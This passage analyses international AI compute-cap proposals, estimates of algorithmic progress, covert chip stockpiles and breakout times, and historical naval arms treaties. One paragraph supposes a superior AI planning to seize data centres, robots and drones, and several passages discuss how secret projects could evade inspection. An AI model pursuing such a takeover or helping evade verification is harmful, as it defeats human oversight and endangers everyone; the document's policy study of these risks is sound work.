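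Plan A's publication rule has the same weakness. The team wants everything it does to be reversible, but governments can't withdraw ten years of research once companies have published it.

Critics and defenders of the AI Futures Project also discussed the alternative of sharing AI research only among vetted people, with Chinese officials stationed in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Fewer outsiders would learn of a dangerous method, but both governments would certainly have it. If the method needed few chips, each government could use it without the other knowing. Their agreement would then depend on both fearing the result too much to try.

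### Taking the industry apart

Plan S, the team's alternative to Plan A, would shut down AI development. As quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, it strictly bans AI research in all major countries, and computer scientists come to regard such work much as biologists regard human cloning. Progress continues at less than a tenth of its old pace. If a sixfold improvement in methods took ten years instead of one, the cap in the earlier example would last 39 years instead of 3.9.

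The reviewer doubts that a ban and a taboo would be enough for a tenfold slowdown. It would probably take intrusive, AI-assisted surveillance, and people would argue endlessly about which research counted. Better AI makes the surveillance easier but leaves less time before the danger, so governments might have only a short period in which the slowdown was both possible and useful.

According to Zvi, the AI Futures Project is sympathetic to Plan S but doesn't recommend it, because the agreement would be hard to get and unlikely to last. Nate Soares of MIRI, who prefers Plan S, doubts that Plan A would work as written. He thinks humans and AIs working together on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. But he can imagine Plan A producing evidence that scares world leaders into switching to Plan S.

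The commenter with the Indian example proposed a version of Plan S in which the United States, its allies and China would destroy a large part of the existing chip stock, the factories, the most advanced machines for printing circuits and the equipment that makes those machines. They would also disperse the engineers so that much of their shared know-how was lost. If the agreement later failed, countries would need perhaps 10–20 years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AI again, which would give them time to negotiate another agreement. Investors would lose a great deal, but Plan A would also cause a crash, which the commenter estimates would be 30–50% as large.

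A member of the AI Futures Project team replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden cluster would matter much more. They imagined a secret project in 2040 with 100,000 chips and methods one or two orders of magnitude better than in 2030. It would be a few years from automating AI research, while everyone else would have learned to live without computers and would still be negotiating.

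The same cluster looks very different under each plan. Every chip in the table counts as one H100. The frozen stock is about the number of frontier chips in the world today, and the smallest stock is an arbitrary 1% of that.

| Declared chips | Hidden cluster with the same methods | Hidden cluster with methods 100 times better |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion (US cap under Plan A, 2032) | 1/50,000 of the declared compute | 1/500 |
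| 20 million (chips frozen) | 1/200 | Half |
| 200,000 (industry dismantled) | Half | 50 times as much |

Under Plan A, the honest countries could outpace such a project as soon as they discovered it, even if it had much better methods. If the world had dismantled its chip industry, they would have almost nothing to compete with, so they would have to find the project and destroy it.

The commenter thinks they could. Chips mostly wear out after about five years, so a project that began in 2030 would need a secret supply of new ones well before 2040. The commenter puts the chance that spies would discover a secret project at more than 70%. The other countries would then very likely bomb it, since they had been serious enough to blow up their own factories. The United States and China might never try, because they would expect this and are afraid of AI themselves.

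A secret project would also find less to seize. If it built a superior AI under Plan A, the AI could plan how to take over a few per cent of the world's enormous data centres, along with existing robots and drones. Without them, it would first have to build factories, which other countries would probably notice. This reply is strong if the AI needs an industrial base to be dangerous, but it fails if a small project can do enough harm with a pathogen or invent weapons that need no visible factories.

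The team also objects that if AI stands still during the agreement and does little useful work, the world gains less from the delay, and a slow race afterwards is less reassuring. The commenter hopes that the world will simply improve over a century, as France and Germany have gone from enemies to friends. Plan A is clearer about how to use the time, but it depends on trusting its AIs with the work.

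### Who gains from each design

| Design | What keeps growing | Who gains most from breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Declared chips, and methods that nobody may use | A government that can protect its own data centres from attack |
| Frozen chips, or Plan A* | Methods in use | A secret project that obtains the methods |
| Plan S with the industry dismantled | Methods, very slowly | Anyone who has hidden working chips |

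A government should prefer Plan A if it distrusts its own monitoring but is confident in its air force, because it can see and destroy large data centres. Freezing the chips is the better choice for a government that trusts its inspectors but doubts its leaders would ever bomb their own country's suppliers.

The choice also affects the balance of power between the United States and China. Under Plan A, China would come much closer to the United States in compute and would catch up in methods, because all research would be public. Davidson fears that if the agreement then collapsed and nobody destroyed the chips, China's greater industrial capacity could let it win the race and leave the world under a single dictator. He doesn't think this risk is decisive, because he expects Plan A to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises this one. But he would prefer a version that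 changes the balance less.

Freezing chips at pre-agreement levels would preserve an American advantage of about ten to one, and China might then refuse to sign. Zvi quotes one commentator who thinks China would plausibly accept equality with the United States in AI but not permanent inferiority, and another who says the United States will insist on staying ahead. If both are right, the chips added under Plan A would be part of what China gets for signing, even though they would make the plan more dangerous if it failed.

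## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls under a cap

If governments freeze the supply of chips, better methods become the main way for a covert project to grow stronger. How fast methods improve also determines how long a compute cap keeps dangerous models out of reach. Estimates of how much they reduce the compute needed for a given capability range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later at the threefold rate. At the sixtyfold rate, it would take three.

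### Four estimates

The threefold figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from an established formula for how badly a model predicts text:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the model's loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. The team assumed that better methods make each parameter and each piece of data more effective at a steady exponential rate. They estimated that rate using 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year, which most people round to three. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the halving time.

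That study covered only pretraining. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* brings in newer models by combining scores on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. It assumes that

C = k log F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and b is the quality of its methods. The factor k says how much capability extra compute buys. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less compute. The team estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because within each generation Meta used the same methods at several sizes. With k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, the needed compute falls about sixfold a year.

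In the same figures, the best models gained 0.55 points a year on this scale, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held fixed, better methods would have added about 0.3 points a year. If methods kept improving at that pace under a compute cap, models would advance a little more than half as fast as they do now.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimated the fall in compute more directly, using an index of ten benchmarks. For each of a dozen score levels, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The slope gives the yearly fall in compute at that level. The median across levels is 16-fold. An average that gives more weight to the levels with better data is 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60. As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company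 Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher with about a tenth of the compute, equivalent to a 40-fold fall per year.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, who worked on both of the earlier studies, reviewed the evidence. His best guess, counting all stages of training, is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold.

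| Estimate | Yearly fall in needed compute | What it covers | How long a thousandfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 6.3 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | Mostly pretraining | 3.9 years |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10-fold | All training | 3.0 years |
| Scher | 16- to 60-fold | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 1.7 to 2.5 years |

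Under Ho's range alone, that margin would run out in anywhere from 1.8 to ten years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold, which excludes Ho's current best guess.

### Why the estimates differ so much

One reason is that the sixfold figure depends on a value of k that comes from just 12 models. The Llama 2 models alone give a fourfold figure, and the Llama 3.1 models give a twentyfold one.

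Scher's estimates vary even more between score levels, from twofold a year to about 30,000-fold. The highest figure comes from a level that Grok 3 reached first with a great deal of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less, and nobody had invented a much better method in that week. Leaving out this level cuts Scher's weighted average from 57-fold to about 25-fold. A critic suspected that a few wasteful models explained the whole result, so Scher removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model and got an average of 44-fold, with the median unchanged. Their forecasts of the following year's fall were closer than the argument suggested, at twentyfold for Scher and about thirteenfold for the critic.

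The 2024 study has a different weakness, because it assumes all developers are equally good at any given time. Parker Whitfill pointed out that this could make the estimate much too high or too low, and Ho concedes that the objection may be devastating. The estimated pace also depends on whether the target is easy or hard. For image recognition, this choice could change the estimate about tenfold, according to *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022).

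The estimates also measure different things. Scher's measures how quickly the compute needed to match a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Unlike the first developer, later developers know that the capability is possible and can train on the stronger model's output. DistilBERT, an early demonstration of this kind of training, known as distillation, kept 97% of a larger model's capability with 3% of the compute.

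As long as nobody breaks the cap, there is no dangerous model to copy, so a covert project trying to build the first one should expect a rate nearer sixfold or tenfold than sixtyfold. The sixtyfold rate applies to capabilities that already exist when the cap begins, and it determines how soon someone could reproduce them on a cluster too small for inspectors to find. This is a particular problem for a cap set below the state of the art, as in the 2025 MIRI draft, because stronger models from before the agreement could still be used to train new ones.

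### What Anthropic disclosed

When Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP, Kaplan added that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in AI capabilities, and that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. According to backslashN, Anthropic has clarified that its figure includes reinforcement learning, so the company had not simply moved compute to a stage of training that the figure leaves out.

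Ho and Scher both had to rely on outside estimates of training compute. If those estimates were too high mainly for recent models, the compute needed for a given capability has been falling faster than their methods show.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It attributes progress at the frontier mainly to compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold over the period it covers, while methods shared across the industry became only 7.5 times as efficient. But it appeared in February 2026, too early to include most of the models Kaplan describes. It also found that the compute developers need for the same capability varies up to 61-fold, so one company could be much more efficient than the industry as a whole, as McCandlish believes Anthropic is.

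A cap written in FLOP therefore allows some developers much more capability than others. With a 61-fold difference in efficiency, the least efficient developer would need about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match what the most efficient could do with 10²⁴.

A ban on runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would have permitted most of Anthropic's 2026 models. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules. Several treaty proposals set the limit a hundred times lower, at 10²⁴ FLOP. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a model as capable as one that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 could be trained under that limit about two and a half years later.

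The disclosure also creates a problem for Plan A, which lets companies publish new methods because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN fears that inspectors may soon be unable to watch every such cluster, or already are. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s, running at 40% of top speed, could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in less than ten months. Its owner would also need the results of many experiments, a lot of which other companies would have published under Plan A.

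### New methods often need little compute

All these rates come from years when developers' compute was growing quickly. A cap might slow the discovery of new methods, because researchers need compute for experiments. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute it took to develop 36 pretraining methods used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors. For each method, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total FLOP of the experiments and the speed of the hardware. He then counted how many of the methods researchers could still have developed under various caps.

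A limit of eight H100s would have excluded only about half of the 36 methods, and so would a compute budget equal to that used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The experiments behind the transformer, the network design used in nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight older chips. Nine of the methods took almost no computation to test. But one of these nine, ZeRO, needed hardware as fast as about 50 H100s, so a chip limit could have blocked it where a FLOP limit would not.

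Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But he didn't measure how much each method improved the models, so losing half the methods could reduce progress by much more or much less than half. Papers also tend to leave out failed experiments, and later teams often spend far more compute confirming that a method works in large models. However, researchers with fewer chips would have used them more carefully, so some of the excluded methods might have appeared anyway.

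A cap may have more effect in future. Excluding methods that needed almost no computation, the FLOP used to develop a new method grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, by 2028 the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which many proposals would ban training runs. But this figure is the total for all the runs in a paper, so researchers could still do the work under a cap that applied to each run separately.

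### Some methods need large runs to pay off

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) concludes that limits on compute may slow algorithmic progress substantially, which seems to contradict Barnett's conclusion.

Researchers removed modern improvements from a small transformer to measure how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements had each cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and together they had cut it by less than a factor of ten. Next, the researchers compared transformers with LSTMs, an older network design, at increasing sizes. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one.

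If these trends extend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023, switching to transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data contributes another factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,400-fold. The first two gains depend on the amount of compute used, and together they account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only twentyfold.

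From 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a given capability fell by an average factor of about 2.1 a year for large training runs, but only 1.3 for very small ones. At the slower rate, a capability that needs 1,000 times the compute a cap allows would fall under the cap in 26 years.

But 1.3-fold is probably much too low for a real cap, which would allow far larger runs than 10¹⁶ FLOP. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the factor of 352 relies on extrapolating a trend over another five orders of magnitude. The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning and better training data. Ho suspects that most recent progress comes from data. A tenfold gain each year would compound to a millionfold over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and he doesn't think their designs differ enough to explain that. Better data can help small models as well as large ones.

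Ho's review compares models trained with similar amounts of compute, and this comparison includes the effect of better data. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores much higher than GPT-3 on a broad knowledge test, with about the same training compute. Such comparisons imply a gain of twofold to fivefold a year. This range may be a better guide to progress under a compute cap than any of the headline estimates, although gpt-oss-20b may have learned from a larger model that a cap would have prohibited.

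### Invented below the cap, most useful above it

The two studies are compatible, because Barnett measures how much compute it takes to discover a method and Gundlach's team measures how much the method helps at different scales. Under a cap of 10²⁰ FLOP, researchers could have invented the transformer but could not legally have used it at the scale where it cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 352.

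Methods like this make a compute cap last longer because they do little for permitted models, but they also increase the reward for breaking it. In the earlier arithmetic, better methods helped everyone equally, so a cheat's only advantage was more compute. If a method instead cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at the permitted scale and a factor of four at the cheat's scale, as in Davidson's made-up example, it multiplies the cheat's advantage by a further 3.6. The algorithmic overhang then grows even though developers are free to use every method they find.

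But the cheat would have to work out which methods to use. Gundlach and colleagues warn that a method may look unimpressive or even harmful in small tests and still be valuable in large runs. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas that look good at small scale fail at large scale. A cheat who relied on methods tested only below the cap would probably waste some large runs, which would take time and make the cheat more likely to be caught.

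Researchers would also adapt to a cap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes an extreme model in which better algorithms help only until they outgrow the available training compute, after which capabilities stagnate. But it adds that people facing a long-term limit might look for methods that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do. Barnett also considers this plausible. Progress might slow when a cap begins, then partly recover as a larger share of research goes into methods that suit a small hidden cluster. Governments that restrict research would have good reason to restrict work on small-scale training first, even though it looks the least threatening.

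### Research by the permitted models

A cap on training doesn't stop people from using existing models for research. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, finding better methods is mostly intellectual work, which AI may be able to take over relatively early.

Skill at choosing experiments would be especially valuable under a cap because it saves compute. If a permitted model halved the compute researchers needed to learn the same amount by choosing better experiments, a group limited to eight H100s could learn as much as an unaided group with 16. That would undo part of the effect of the strict limit that Barnett considered.

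Under a cap on measured capability, that saving would stop growing once people had learned to get the most out of the best permitted model. Under a compute cap, the permitted models would keep improving, and each generation could help find the methods for the next.

AI may already be speeding up the discovery of methods, but outsiders can't easily tell. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a study of this by the evaluation group METR, which had close access to Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret what they had seen.

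*nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers another explanation for the recent acceleration at Anthropic. The company's models began to improve about twice as fast in late 2025, but OpenAI's had done the same in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause. Both companies may have sped up because they started using reinforcement learning for reasoning on a large scale, which Anthropic did later. If that is right, the acceleration is poor evidence that permitted models could keep progress going under a cap.

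### What to measure

AI companies could settle much of this by training models with old and new methods on the same amount of compute. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the second model with 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new methods seem to have cut the needed compute 3.3-fold. But part of that gain may depend on the larger run. To find out, the company also trains a model with the 2026 methods on only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold.

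Davidson expects the correction to be small for companies that measure their progress every few months. It could be much larger for a cap set far below the frontier, because methods designed for 10²⁶ FLOP would have to work at 10²⁴ FLOP.

Companies could therefore test each year's methods at 10²², 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP. If an agreement banned runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the smallest test would show how much someone with an unmonitored cluster could gain, the middle one would show how fast legal models would improve, and the largest would show how much a developer could gain by cheating. They should run each test with and without training data from stronger models, since developers under a cap may have no stronger model to learn from. Companies would also need to run the largest test before an agreement banned it.

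These tests would still use methods that researchers found with plenty of compute. Ho also suggests studying how fast software improves when researchers are short of compute. A company could give one team a small, fixed compute budget and the best current AI models for a year, then compare its discoveries with those of an unrestricted team. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how much of their research AI does and how they allocate compute. Those figures would help show whether the restricted team's conditions were realistic. If the team's methods halved the compute needed each year, a thousandfold margin would last ten years under a similar cap, compared with three years if they still cut it tenfold each year.

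## How much a larger stock of chips speeds up a defector

A defector gains more from better methods when it has more chips to run them on. A country that breaks a cap openly can use every AI chip on its territory, so it benefits as the stock grows. A secret project has only the chips it managed to hide, perhaps a hundredth or a thousandth of the world's total, and may gain nothing from that growth.

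### The growth a cap would leave

By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The compute in newly sold chips now grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. This growth comes from both higher spending and better chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the improvement in performance per dollar at 49% a year since 2023. There was almost no improvement until mid-2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips.

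A cap on training would remove only some of the demand for chips. At the end of 2025, the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total. Much of the rest went to uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. Even the leading developers use little of their compute for the runs a cap would forbid. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving customers. If all five developers divided their compute in these proportions and together held half of the world's total, banning their final training runs would free about 3% of the world's compute, and ending all their research would free about 30%.

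The next table shows how the stock would change in the three years after 2025 at different levels of spending, if performance per dollar keeps rising 49% a year and no chips are retired.

| Yearly spending on AI chips | Stock after three years, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| Rises fast enough for new compute to grow 2.5-fold a year | 17 times |
| Stays at the 2025 level | 5.7 times |
| Drops by 30%, then stays flat | 4.3 times |
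| Drops by half, then stays flat | 3.3 times |

Spending could fall further than this, since some customers buy AI services because they expect models to improve. Chips might also improve more slowly if chipmakers earned less from them. But even if performance per dollar stopped rising, three more years of spending at the 2025 level would triple the stock. Without a separate limit on chips, a cap would slow the growth of the compute overhang considerably but not stop it.

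### Fivefold or square root

How much this growth shortens a breakout depends on which of two rules better describes how compute speeds up research. Under the AI Futures Project's fivefold rule (five times the speed for ten times the compute), a 100-fold increase in compute makes research 25 times faster and cuts a one-year breakout to about two weeks. Under Gan's square-root rule, which Gan calls an assumption, not an estimate, research is 10 times faster and the breakout takes about five weeks.

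A government that needed a week to confirm a breach and two more to respond would be a week late in the first case and have about two weeks to spare in the second.

The choice of rule also changes how long a cap can go without a limit on chips. For breakout time to fall from a year to a month, the stock must grow 35-fold under the fivefold rule and 144-fold under the square-root rule. If the stock triples every year, that takes 3.2 and 4.5 years respectively. If spending stays at the 2025 level, it takes about seven and nearly eleven years. In the simple version of Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time after two years would be 3.4 months under the fivefold rule, compared with 5.1 months under Gan's own rule.

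### Whether AI researchers can stand in for chips

Once AI systems do the research, chips have two uses. They run the AI researchers, and they run the experiments those researchers design. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model both. In their model, algorithms improve at the rate

θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ,

where A is the quality of today's algorithms, K is the compute used for experiments and L is the research labour, human or AI. The exponent φ describes whether new ideas get easier or harder to find, λ allows for the waste when many researchers work in parallel, and θ is a constant. Doubling both K and L doubles F.

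A defector with 100 times the chips can run 100 times as many experiments and AI researchers, so its research runs 100^λ times as fast. The fivefold rule amounts to a λ of about 0.7 and the square-root rule to a λ of 0.5. Whitfill and Wu estimate how easily labour can replace compute, rather than λ itself. That matters most to a project with few chips, which can run more AI researchers on the same hardware as its methods improve. Its research may keep accelerating if labour can replace experiments, but otherwise the researchers end up waiting for chips.

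Whitfill and Wu studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded between 2014 and 2024 as compute became much cheaper relative to salaries. Their first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58, and anything above 1 means that the two can replace each other fairly easily. Their second estimate measures compute by how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments became more expensive faster than salaries rose, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them. The second estimate is about zero, which means that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

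In the second version, more chips can also help less than either rule predicts. If a defector uses 100 times the compute to train models 100 times larger, it can't run any more near-frontier experiments than before.

The data aren't enough to determine which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, an assumption based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in the same year implies that final training runs used the smaller share of compute. The exact ratio doesn't matter if it stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both results could be wrong.

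More recent evidence suggests that labour can replace some compute. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI systems choose experiments. It reports that requiring Claude Opus 5.0 to keep thinking between experiments made it 1.38 times as efficient with experimental compute and raised the total cost by 53%. The 95% confidence interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

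Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask whether research would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. They use r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For image recognition, the central estimate of r is 1.4, so each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.6 times the cumulative effort of the last. But each doubling also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, which is more than enough to keep research accelerating. Estimates for other fields range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles, and their best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites newer central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9.

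If r is above 1, a larger stock of chips gives a defector a faster start, and progress then speeds up by itself. If r is below 1, the larger stock still helps, but progress gradually slows. But the estimates of r come from a period when researchers' compute grew every year, so some of the progress credited to research effort may have come from the chips. Eth and Davidson accept that r could be significantly lower with a fixed stock.

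This applies best to a cap set near the point where AI can do all of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that if AI systems can do only part of it, a shortage of human researchers can hold back the rest, making extra chips less useful. That shortage may be easing. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR's estimates imply that AI already makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast.

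### Steps that take calendar time

Some steps take as long with a million chips as with a thousand. If an experiment has to run for a week before anyone can interpret it, and the next one depends on the result, more chips won't shorten the sequence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions how long it can take to learn whether a new method improved a model.

Suppose that two months of a twelve-month breakout consist of such steps and that only the other ten speed up.

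| Growth in chips | Fivefold rule | Square-root rule | Fivefold rule, two months fixed | Square-root rule, two months fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.4 months | 3.8 months | 4.0 months | 5.2 months |
| 100-fold | 2 weeks | 5 weeks | 2.4 months | 3.0 months |
| 10,000-fold | 14 hours | 4 days | 2.0 months | 2.1 months |

With a large enough stock, the fixed steps take up nearly all of the breakout time, so it hardly matters which rule is right. Governments would then have about two months to respond, however many more chips the defector had.

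But nobody knows how long the fixed steps are. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* finds no direct evidence on how much they could slow research. Training runs are the most familiar slow step, but more chips could shorten them. They take months because developers choose to train very large models on the chips they have. The largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% of its top speed, it could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 19 days. A data centre ten times larger could do the same in two days if the work could be divided well enough among its chips.

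Eth and Davidson also expect better methods to shorten training runs and experiments. AI researchers could stop an experiment once the result was clear, or learn from much smaller ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. These workarounds are plausible, but each takes time to develop and test, so a defector probably couldn't use them all from the first day.

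Construction is a firmer limit. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so in a breakout lasting weeks or months, a defector can use only the chips already running when it breaks the cap.

### Open and covert breaches

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A government that broke a cap openly could take over most of its country's share, including chips that had been serving customers, while a covert project would have far less compute.

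The table compares how long each would need for work that would take one month on all the world's chips.

| Chips available | Fivefold rule | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 72% | 1.3 months | 1.2 months |
| China, 10% | 5 months | 3.2 months |
| Covert project, 1.4% | 20 months | 8.5 months |
| Covert project, 0.1% | 10 years | 2.6 years |

The fivefold rule is the more worrying one for an open breach after years of growth, but it is more reassuring about a covert breach, because a project with very little compute is very slow if compute matters a great deal. The worst cases for the two kinds of breach therefore come from different rules.

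An open breach gives the other parties immediate warning, so they have almost the whole breakout time to respond. The breach can still be fast because the chips are already installed. In an example from Larsen and Dean, a company cuts the share of its compute used for capabilities research from 64% to 19%. Switching back would immediately multiply its research compute by 3.4, making its research about twice as fast under either rule.

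Growth also makes it harder to check how countries use their declared chips. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a laboratory that normally spends half its compute on capabilities research. If compute quadruples every year, the laboratory can start a year late and run the same programme with an eighth of its compute. If it started three years late, it would need less than 1%. These shares don't depend on how much research gains from extra chips, because the late programme uses the same amount of compute as the original. Inspectors would therefore have to account for a larger share of the declared chips' use every year to rule out a full-speed programme.

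The table's two figures for a covert project come from the AI Futures Project. The organization considers a well-run Chinese effort that begins diverting chips a year before the agreement, while the United States carries out the plan's policies competently. It estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

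Past experience suggests a higher figure. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Even the low end is about 1.5% of all the AI compute sold by then. Inspectors might find many of these chips in ordinary data centres, so the share that stays hidden could be smaller. But the comparison shows how much the AI Futures Project's range depends on governments enforcing the rules better than they have so far.

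A small share can also be a large number of chips. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. If a project could use them together at 40% of top speed, it could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in ten days to five months. It would have little chance of overtaking countries with hundreds of times as many chips once they responded. But if its goal was a model that could help design a pathogen, those countries' larger stock would matter much less.

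### A hidden stock over time

If no more chips leak to a hidden project, its share of the world's compute shrinks as the declared stock grows. A project that begins with 1% has less than 0.2% after three years of chip spending at the 2025 level. That makes it easier for honest countries to outpace the project, but it can still train the same models as before.

Rapid growth also gives a defector more chances to add hidden chips. Suppose the declared stock grows 100-fold, as it does in Plan A by 2033. If one in every 10,000 new chips went missing, a hidden stock that began at 1% of the original total would double, even though governments would be missing a hundred times smaller a share of new chips than of old ones. If governments froze the total number of chips, only replacement chips could go missing.

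Hidden chips also age, though slowly. Developers typically stop training frontier models on a chip about 3.9 years after its release, mainly because newer chips do more work for the same money and electricity. A secret project that couldn't get newer chips would keep the old ones until they failed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says only that AI hardware generally lasts several years and that its exact lifespan is disputed.

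If a fifth of the hidden chips failed each year, about a third would be left after five years and a tenth after ten. If methods stayed the same, the project's research would then run at between a fifth and a third of its original speed after ten years. But if better methods cut the compute needed for a dangerous model by more than a factor of 1.25 a year, training one would take the project less time each year despite the failures. The slowest rate in the evidence is slightly faster than that, at the 1.3-fold a year that Gundlach and colleagues found for very small training runs. Governments can therefore expect a hidden stock to become less dangerous with age only if they also nearly stop progress in methods.

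## What happened to earlier treaties when technology improved under their limits

No AI cap has existed long enough for anyone to see whether it weakens with age. But governments have set fixed limits on warships, missiles, uranium enrichment and ozone-destroying chemicals while the technology kept improving. Such a limit can erode, meaning that everyone obeys it but it restrains them less each year. It can also collapse because a party cheats or leaves. These outcomes need separate explanations because an eroded treaty may still collapse for reasons unrelated to technology.

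### Battleships, 1922–1936

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning larger battle fleets. In February 1922 they signed a treaty in Washington with France and Italy that capped each country's total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924) gives the caps as 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions none of the five could start building one for ten years. The United States gave up 13 ships it was already building and turned two of them into the aircraft carriers Lexington and Saratoga, under a clause that let each country make two such conversions.

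The negotiators expected ships to improve. They allowed existing battleships up to 3,000 tons of extra protection against aircraft and submarines, but mostly ruled out bigger guns and thicker side armour. They also required a conference after eight years to consider changes in view of "technical and scientific developments". All five countries would have to agree to any change.

The treaty capped the total tonnage of aircraft carriers but not the number of submarines or of cruisers up to 10,000 tons, so navies competed in those ships instead. It also froze fortifications on many Pacific islands, which left the US Navy without strong bases near Japan. American admirals responded by redesigning their ships, the historian Roger Dingman writes for the U.S. Naval Institute. By the mid-1930s the United States was planning submarines and carriers that could travel twice as far as their predecessors.

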